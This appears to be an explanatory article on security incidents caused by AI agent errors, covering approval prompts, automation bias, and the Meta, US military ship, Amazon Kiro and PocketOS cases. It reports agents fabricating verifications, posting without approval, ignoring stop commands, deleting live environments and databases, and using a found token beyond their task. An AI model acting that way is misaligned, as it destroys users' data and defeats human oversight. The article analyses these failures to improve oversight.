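# Security incidents from AI agent errors that human supervisors miss

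## How an agent's error gets past its supervisor

An AI agent is an AI model that can use software tools and take many steps towards a task with little human direction. Companies now let agents write code, change settings on live computer systems, answer technical questions and run security tests. A supervisor, often the engineer who gave the agent the task, usually has the job of checking this work before or after it takes effect. An undetected error is an agent's mistake that takes effect before anyone responsible recognises it. Many undetected errors cause an hour of confusion, but others expose or destroy customers' data or take a service offline.

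### What agents do and what they can reach

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system whose tools let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that an agent works in a loop in which it plans, acts and observes the outcome. The model does the planning. A layer of software called the harness turns the model's output into real commands and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold a command until a person allows it, but this checkpoint is a software setting that someone can usually switch off.

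Some of this work directly affects security. An agent may change who can read or alter data, edit the code that guards money or personal records, or operate a production system, which is a live system that real users depend on. It may also run security tests, attacking a system with the owner's permission to find weak spots. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) contained all of these kinds of work, including fixes to live web applications, cryptocurrency trades and attempts at credential theft. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Both figures are rough because an AI model classified the actions and Anthropic could not tell how many of the riskier ones were simulations.

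The harm one mistake can do depends heavily on the agent's reach, meaning the systems, data, money or people its action can affect. Reach depends on the agent's permissions, so an agent with an administrator's password to the customer database has extensive reach even when its task is trivial.

### Why a deletion or an outage is a security matter

Security specialists judge harm by three properties. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it. Availability means users can reach data and services when they need them. A thief who copies a password file breaks confidentiality. An agent that wipes a production database breaks integrity and availability, even if no attacker is involved.

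The law partly supports treating an agent's error as a security incident. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive (2022) defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of network services. The definition does not require an attacker or bad intent. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses a statutory definition with two parts. The first covers threats to integrity, confidentiality or availability "without lawful authority". An agent working with valid credentials does not clearly fit this part, and all seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker. The second part covers breaches of security policy, which includes an agent's mistake if it broke the organisation's own rules.

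A near miss is an error that someone or something stopped before it caused harm. The EU's definition is slightly wider because it also includes events that "did not materialise", even if only luck prevented them.

### One change to a database, and four chances to stop it

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to get the monthly sales report working for the company's analysts. The report needs refund figures, so the agent copies the refund records, which include customers' bank account numbers, into a group of tables named "sales". Several steps later, the agent runs a one-line command that lets every analyst read everything in "sales". The report now works, but forty analysts can also look up customers' bank details.

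This error is an honest mistake, in which the agent copied the account numbers along with the refund amounts. If the engineer had written that bank details must stay in the payments system, the same command would be wrongdoing, meaning an action that breaks an agent's instructions or an evident rule, whether or not the agent is conscious. The distinction can be unclear because people will disagree about which unwritten rules are evident. Permissions do not settle it either, since the agent in this example was technically allowed to run the command. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission tools separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

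**Reading the agent's advice.** In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, calls this level "assist". At the next level, "approve", the agent acts but must ask before certain steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Under "assist", the engineer at the shop sees a fluent explanation and a short command to paste in, but can't see whether the agent ever looked at the contents of "sales".

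The explanation may include a check that never happened. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed agent runs to their first fault, which in 25 runs was a fabrication, such as a made-up fact or a verification that the agent had not performed. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The tasks were question-answering and programming with no people involved, and an AI labelled the faults, so the proportions may not carry over to offices. Fabrication is still a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work. According to Salerno and colleagues, practitioners largely rely on what they can observe, such as outputs, changes, logs and reasoning traces, and are less clear about the agent's decisions and use of data.

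An approval request asks a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action. Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about one command or call at a time, and in some the only choices are allow and deny. Suppose an agent copies refund records containing bank details into "sales" and, several steps later, asks an engineer to let analysts read the tables there. The analysts are the right people and "sales" sounds like the right data, but the request doesn't mention the bank details or the earlier copying.

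Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this pattern a cumulative authorization failure. In their example a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file. Tool, recipient and file name are all fine. To see what a better prompt might do, they gave 80 volunteers one of four designs:

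- a short description of the action;
- the description plus the exact details of the command;
- the details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order;
- the same facts as in the log design, with the earlier steps linked to the pending action in one statement of its combined effect.

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompts showed more information, but no prompt design prevented every unsafe approval. A full log would have helped the engineer at the shop only if the engineer had connected two entries, which can be far apart. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and its visible symptom appeared after about another two-thirds of the run.

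**Reviewing the finished change.** Many teams keep access rules in files alongside their program code, so a change to the rules arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. The reviewer sees one added line that looks like dozens of others. The pull request does not show the copied refund records, because the agent copied them by running a command inside the database. The copies already exist, so refusing the pull request keeps the analysts out but leaves the bank details where they should not be. If the agent changed the live access rules directly, there is no pull request to review.

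Developers who review an agent's code carefully often seem to give its actions less scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. About half of the developers surveyed also said they struggle to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The answers are self-reported, and people tend to flatter themselves on such questions, so the true figures could well be worse.

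**Responding to an alert.** Once the new rule is live, monitoring software might flag that an analyst's account has read thousands of rows from a table it had never opened before. The alert shows the person on call an account name, a table name and a time, but not why the account has access or whether anyone meant it to. The access is valid, so the activity looks like ordinary work. Nelson and colleagues note that telling whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis, which needs records. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents do.

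The exposure window is the time between an error taking effect and someone stopping it. At the shop, it closes when somebody withdraws the analysts' access, but the analysts still have any files they have already downloaded. If the logs show that no analyst opened the table, the shop has had a near miss under the EU's wider definition. Without logs, nobody can tell whether it was a near miss.

### No review, a miss, a misjudgement or a catch

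Accounts of AI accidents often describe a failure of human oversight. This can mean that the supervisor never saw the action, looked at it and noticed nothing wrong, or read a warning and drew the wrong conclusion, and these failures need largely different remedies.

Often no one reviewed the agent's action. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had run 750 sessions. Across the company's wider customer base, human involvement was visible for 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic does not read this as neglect, since experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. That reasoning is fair for a long coding job, where a person can see the work going wrong and step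 in, but weaker for a change of access rights that takes effect in a second. Sometimes the system is also designed to skip review. Even at the "approve" level of *PegasusAI Studio*, edits inside the user's own workflow and data folders go ahead without a prompt.

A miss is an error that a reviewer looked at but failed to catch, and the miss rate is the share of reviewed errors that are missed. If an agent makes 100 errors, nobody reviews 60 of them, and reviewers catch 30 of the other 40, the miss rate is 10 in 40, or 25%, yet 70 errors take effect. A company that blamed its reviewers for all 70 would spend money on training them, even though nobody had shown them 60 of those errors. In real records, missed and unreviewed errors are hard to distinguish, because a log entry that says "approved" looks the same whether the person studied the command or clicked from habit. Approval fatigue, the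 decline in scrutiny when a person must answer many requests, makes the habitual click more likely.

One well-studied reason supervisors miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An engineer can make an error of commission by approving the command because the agent recommended it, or an error of omission by never thinking about bank details because the agent raised no concern about them. Experts are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI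 system suggested the wrong category.

Research on this problem began in aviation and industrial control rooms, where automation had left pilots and plant operators mostly watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Flight-simulator studies summarised in *Check the box!* found that crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it. Making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce the bias.

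A supervisor misjudges a warning when they see it but explain it away. For example, the engineer on call reads the alert about the analyst's account, remembers that the analysts have a new report this month, and closes the alert. The explanation is reasonable and partly true. The engineer needed a reason to doubt it, such as a note that the table held bank details. A more prominent alert would have made little difference.

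People can catch an error at any of the four points, but an earlier catch is worth more. If the engineer lists the tables in "sales" before answering the approval request, finds the refund records and refuses, the shop has a near miss and some cleanup to do. If a colleague discovers the error from a second alert three weeks later, the exposure window is already three weeks long. By then, someone may have misread a prompt and someone may have dismissed the first alert, so a useful account of an accident has to cover what happened at each point.

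## False statements that people acted on at Meta and in the US military

In the online shop example, the agent ran the harmful command itself. An AI system can also cause a security incident when a person acts on its false answer. In March 2026, a Meta employee followed an agent's wrong technical advice and exposed sensitive data to other staff. Something similar nearly happened in the US military that spring, when forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Meta has confirmed the outline of its incident, but the US government has not confirmed the story about the ship, so that account is less certain.

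### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked one of the company's internal agents to analyse it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only this engineer should have seen the agent's answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee then followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

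Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal severity scale. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. So a Sev 1 rating apparently does not require proof that anyone misused data.

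Clayton's statement that no user data was mishandled could mean that nobody leaked the data or that nobody opened it at all, and it does not cover company data. As with the online shop, only complete access logs could show whether the incident was a near miss or a breach of confidentiality, and Meta's published statements don't describe its logs.

The press accounts agree on the main events, but they all draw on an earlier story by The Information, a technology news outlet, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted "over two hours", while The Verge and The Decoder say just under two hours, a minor difference. ITPro also mentions "huge amounts" of company data, while the other two give no quantity.

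Who followed the advice matters more, but none of the three accounts makes this clear. The Decoder describes "a second employee", which could mean the person who had asked the question or someone else who read the thread. If it was the person who had asked, then the person who decided to trust the answer had just asked the forum because they didn't know it. The accounts also don't describe the question, the advice or the change that the employee made.

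The engineer who called the agent had no chance to check its answer before it went up, because the agent posted without asking. A harness that held every forum post for approval would have allowed that check, but the engineer might still have approved the post. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer planned to publish the answer anyway. Someone who passes a colleague's question to an agent may also not know the subject well enough to spot a plausible mistake.

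Testing the advice would probably have been more reliable than reading it carefully. The employee could have made the change on a test copy of the system, then tried to open protected data from an account that should not have access. If the data opened, the employee would have known the advice was wrong, even without understanding why. Nobody outside Meta has the technical details needed to judge how easy this test would have been.

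Nor has Meta publicly explained why the employee didn't run one. Clayton said only that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". Automation bias is an obvious possible explanation, but there are more ordinary ones. A setting that gives too many people access produces no error message, so the work can look finished if the original problem goes away. Someone reading the agent's answer could also assume that the engineer who used the agent had already reviewed it.

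Clayton pointed out that a disclaimer in the post's footer identified the author as an automated bot, and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. But the employee needed to know whether anyone had tested the answer, which they couldn't learn from this kind of disclaimer.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The second case became public on September 18, 2026, in the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The story described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

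The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces. The analyst asked an AI chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings", according to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). (Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals.) From this mixture, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

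It is not clear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. One of CNN's sources called it a hallucination, the usual word for a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. But a model can also reach a false conclusion without inventing anything. Suppose a manifest lists industrial pumps, and an intercepted message links pumps of the same type to a weapons laboratory. Both facts could be true even if the pumps on this ship were going to a water company. A bad inference like this is harder to notice than an invented fact, because someone checking it would find genuine sources and would have to realize that they don't support the conclusion, whereas an invented fact would have no source.

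The tool may also have been a plain chatbot rather than an agent. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). The tool had at least some of an agent's abilities if it searched classified databases by itself, but if the analyst pasted the material in, it only produced an answer. In either case, a person decided to believe the answer and send it on.

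The whole account comes from anonymous sources, and some details are better supported than others. The table uses the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and the summary by Israel National News.

| Detail in CNN's story | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
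| Military planes were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Hallucinations of this type had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check how false the report was. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, only that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Four sources make it likely that the military was acting on a bad report. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and a boarding could also have ended in a diplomatic dispute without shooting.

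Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and learned that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. CNN's account, as other outlets relay it, does not include the hour of the discovery, how long the report had been circulating by then, or why someone took a closer look, so it is unknown how much luck contributed to catching the error.

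Some retellings are muddled on points that matter for blame. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the problem, but in the passage that Slashdot quotes, the analyst compiled the report and officials found the problem. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while the news agency AFP's text below it blames the chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, but CNN had two sources for each.

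### Why nobody traced the claim to its evidence

To expose the falsehood, someone had to ask which item on the manifest was supposed to be a weapons component, and which intercepted message or public document identified it as one. The officials who "dug deeper" presumably asked something like this. The analyst already had the intelligence about the manifest and could have asked first. It is unclear from CNN's story, as relayed, whether the analyst checked and missed the error or never checked.

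The officials who received the report had a better excuse. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Military decision-makers routinely rely on such documents, usually with good reason, because a finished report implies that an analyst has weighed the sources. Here, the second use of AI supplied the format without that work. People are more likely to doubt a claim in a chatbot window than the same claim in a standard report, which looks like the considered view of a military command. The officials learned of the AI's involvement only when they investigated, which suggests that the report did not mention it.

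A label might have prompted someone to look sooner, but the Meta employee had one and followed the advice anyway. A list of the sources behind each important claim would have been more useful to the officials, because they could have checked the sources without knowing anything about AI.

CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Schuler points out that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require military systems to be traceable and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over their use. But a general duty to use judgement doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the output, so each reader can assume that somebody earlier checked it.

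The department was meanwhile pushing to adopt AI quickly. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to AI. A memo on the strategy, which The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN's story, promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. One source told CNN, in a line that Ornedo repeats, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Nobody has shown that the pressure for speed affected the analyst, but many more people can now do what the analyst did.

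Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded within days by asking for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", which is more cautious wording than most headlines used. It also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, the Minab error was of a different kind, because a system can process old data correctly and still pick the wrong target. To catch the error, someone would have had to check the date of the data. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

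The senators also asked the investigators to find out whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. This may be their most useful request, because a source told CNN that such hallucinations were not isolated. The senators want strong tradecraft standards (professional rules for handling evidence) to ensure that no circulated intelligence product contains an AI-generated error. No review can guarantee that, but a more modest rule could require someone to trace the key claims to their sources before forces move, and an inspector could at least check whether people had followed it.

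### Whether acting on bad AI advice is an AI failure

Many people would object that these were human errors, not AI incidents, and Meta more or less argues this. Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that a human could have given the same wrong advice. The argument applies at least as well to the ship incident. The analyst chose the tool, trusted it and circulated the result, and officers who weren't using a chatbot sent up the planes. CNN presented the danger as people making momentous decisions on false information, rather than AI going out of control.

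Two of the headlines about Meta used the phrase "rogue AI", which is a poor description of an inaccurate answer. The phrase better fits an incident from the month before, which The Decoder also describes, because in that case the agent did the damage itself. Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, reported that an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw had deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to, and had ignored her commands to stop.

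People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. That analysts made such a similar mistake then is a reason to doubt that a chatbot was entirely to blame for the 2026 episode.

A human could have given the same advice, but might not have given it as often or in the same way. The Verge notes that a person might have tested further and made a fuller judgement before sharing the answer. A colleague who posts under their own name will also have to defend the advice if it goes wrong, and may well add "I haven't tried this". To settle the matter, Meta would have to compare how often its employees' answers and its agents' answers lead to incidents, but neither the company's statements nor the press accounts contain such a comparison.

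Clayton's claim that the agent took no action except to respond also leaves out the forum post, an action that bypassed the only review between the agent and its readers. If the agent had been told to reply privately, or if it was evident that it needed approval, the post was wrongdoing in the sense used here, while the bad advice was an honest mistake. If the engineer merely expected a private reply, and the people who set up the agent had let it post freely, much of the fault is theirs. The objection is stronger in the ship case, because nobody has reported that the chatbot did anything its user had not asked for.

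Even so, neither event would have happened without a false statement from an AI. If the agent's answer had been correct, the Meta employee could have followed it without exposing anything. If the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly, or responded that it couldn't, the analyst would have had no nuclear shipment to report. A single sceptical reader could also have prevented either event. When a faulty AI output and a careless human decision both contribute to an incident, investigators lose information if they record only one of them.

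The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Verge's article, lists the Meta case as incident 1471, under a title that includes "reportedly" and "allegedly". An OECD monitor also classifies the case as an AI incident, and its page, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, describes the AI's involvement as "clear and direct". That description deserves little weight, because the page's text is marked as AI-generated and carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The page also contains a small error of the kind at issue here, since it refers to "Meta's OpenClaw" although Clayton had said only that the agent was "similar in nature" to OpenClaw.

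It seems reasonable to call both events AI incidents, as long as the label doesn't imply that the AI was solely to blame. Blaming only the person or only the AI could leave part of the problem unfixed. If Meta treated its incident purely as an engineer's lapse, it would naturally tell engineers to be more careful, and the agent could go on posting untested answers. If the military treated the ship incident purely as a chatbot's failure, it might buy a more accurate chatbot and leave its reports unchecked. Readers would then have even less reason to doubt the next report, and the remaining errors could be harder to catch.

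Both cases also show that an agent's permissions don't fully measure the harm it can cause. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the Meta agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and only needed a human to trust its output. Kairinos has a product to sell, but his point is sound. A person who trusts an agent's answer can act on it with all of their own permissions. The Meta agent apparently changed no access settings, and the chatbot could not order an aircraft into the air, but the people who read their output had the authority to do so.

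A company that restricts its agents to giving advice has therefore removed less of the risk than it may think. It also needs to check the action, whoever suggested it. At Meta, an automatic test could check every change to access rules by attempting access from an account that should be refused. For an interception at sea, a second analyst could trace the main claim to its sources before any aircraft takes off. Such checks take time, which is scarce in a war, and would be wasteful for trivial decisions. But they would catch bad advice from a colleague as readily as from an agent. Such a check might have prevented the inspection of the Yinhe.

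## Live systems deleted without a second check at Amazon and PocketOS

The AI's mistakes at Meta and in the US military could do no harm until a person acted on them, but an agent with enough permissions can do the damage itself. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted the environment of a live service, which stayed down for 13 hours. In April 2026, another agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. Neither deletion needed a second person's approval. An agent from the coding company Replit had already deleted a customer's live database in July 2025.

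### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and storage to other companies. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a customer-facing AWS system had failed in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, change it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper had four sources, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course. An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding a broken test environment is reasonable because nobody depends on it, but when the environment is live, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

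Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, and only in one of its 39 regions, one of two in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which it called "brief" without saying how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The outage is therefore undisputed, but the account of the deletion depends on anonymous sources. Quinn (2026) adds in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds systems from templates, but gives no source for this.

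The Financial Times described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then confirmed to GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

### How an agent inherits an engineer's permissions

A cloud system usually authorizes a command by checking the credentials sent with it. An engineer who signs in receives a role, which is a named set of permissions. If an agent works inside that engineer's session, its commands carry the same credentials, so the system treats them as the engineer's own. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

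Companies often require a colleague to approve any change to a production system, for example through a pull request. This protects the system only if there is no other way to change it. An engineer's role may also allow direct commands, perhaps because somebody once needed them in an emergency, and these take effect without the colleague's approval. An engineer may know that direct commands are for emergencies, and may avoid them for fear of blame. An agent with the same role may have no information about this custom, and if it uses a direct command to fix a fault, the command will work.

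Amazon's explanation is consistent with this, but the company hasn't published enough detail to confirm exactly what happened. It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role. The Financial Times reported that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, but users can change which actions it may take. Amazon has not said how the engineer had configured it in December. Either the engineer approved the deletion, having misjudged or missed the danger, or Kiro didn't ask and nobody reviewed it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that there was no review. Even with the default setting, the request would have gone to the engineer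 already using the agent, so it could not have replaced a colleague's approval.

### Whether the cause was user error

Amazon blamed user error and said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. This argument has some merit, because a role with too many permissions is dangerous whoever holds it, and older kinds of automation have caused worse outages. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a 15-hour AWS failure in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and that Amazon blamed on a bug in automation software. Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. If that many engineers use a tool, it will be in use during some outages it did not cause.

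The misconfigured role explains how the deletion was possible, but not why anyone would choose to delete a live environment. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the agent made that choice. An engineer who knew that customers were using the service might well have tried a less drastic repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures that would let outsiders check.

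After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", staff training and other safeguards. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That criticism seems weak, because companies also add safeguards after human mistakes, and peer review can catch mistakes by both people and AI agents.

The phrase "production access" could mean that a colleague must approve each change, or only that a colleague must agree to let the engineer into the live system. If only entry needs approval, the engineer could get it for a routine repair and then hand the session to an agent that chooses to delete something. The rule also needs reviewers who have time to do the work. Quinn objects that Amazon has been laying off the people who would do it, and sending reviewers every routine change could cause approval fatigue.

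Another Amazon team has since limited what its agent can do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own servers. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. During one night-time alarm, it posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. A wrong diagnosis could still mislead that engineer, as the wrong answer misled the employee at Meta. But with read-only credentials, the agent could not delete an environment even if no one were watching it.

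### The dispute over Amazon's internal documents

Amazon was again arguing with the Financial Times three weeks after its reply about Kiro. Amazon's retail website had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. The worst lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, reviewed the failures at a weekly meeting.

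An internal document for that meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and found that someone had deleted this reference before the meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). CNBC also saw internal documents and reported the deletion (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Someone may have deleted the reference to protect Amazon's AI products, or to correct a draft that overstated the role of AI. Outsiders can't tell which without the incident records behind the document.

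Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. This argument resembles Meta's defence of its agent and has the same weakness, since the engineer made the error by following the tool's advice.

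Amazon also denied a report, relayed in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. But Treadwell did write that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a 90-day programme in which two people had to review each change to about 335 critical systems. The denial and NDTV's account could both be literally true, because a rule for every change to a critical system is not a special rule for engineers who use AI.

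NDTV reports that the same documents attribute about 120,000 lost orders to an outage on March 2, which the AI tool Q helped trigger, and 6.3 million to an outage on March 5. The documents blame the larger outage on a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Nobody has reported that an agent made that change. If the figures are right, Amazon's largest loss of orders that week came from a missing second check, whether or not AI was involved.

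### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its live data with the hosting provider Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026. The fullest accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and from Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each had a reason to blame the other's company, but they agree on most of the sequence of events.

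Crane's company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files. It needed a credential that Railway would accept, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. An API token is a string of characters that lets a program use a service without a password, and PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains.

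The agent then sent Railway a one-line request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway had not given the API the same protection. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded on X that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

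Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it carried unlimited rights. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that customers could not easily see which kind they were creating. The token in this incident gave access to everything in the account, but a narrower one might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict which part of an account a token can access, not what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service might still have allowed its holder to delete the volume.

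In Amazon's case, AWS reportedly gave Kiro the engineer's permissions on purpose. Nobody at PocketOS gave the agent permission to manage volumes, but it could read the files on a developer's machine, one of which contained a credential that allowed far more than its owner realised. An agent can use any password or token it can find, so it is hard to judge from its settings alone what it can do.

Crane does not say in the post whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands. An approval request might have helped, because a developer would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and could have stopped the command. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so nothing in it would have corrected a developer who assumed the agent was tidying up staging. A prompt that looked up the volume and displayed "production database, in use" would have been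 much harder to approve by mistake. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway would then perform the check even if the developer had switched off every prompt in Cursor.

### What happened to the backups

Crane contacted Railway's leadership within ten minutes. The production data was gone, and so were the backups that PocketOS could see, because deleting a Railway volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

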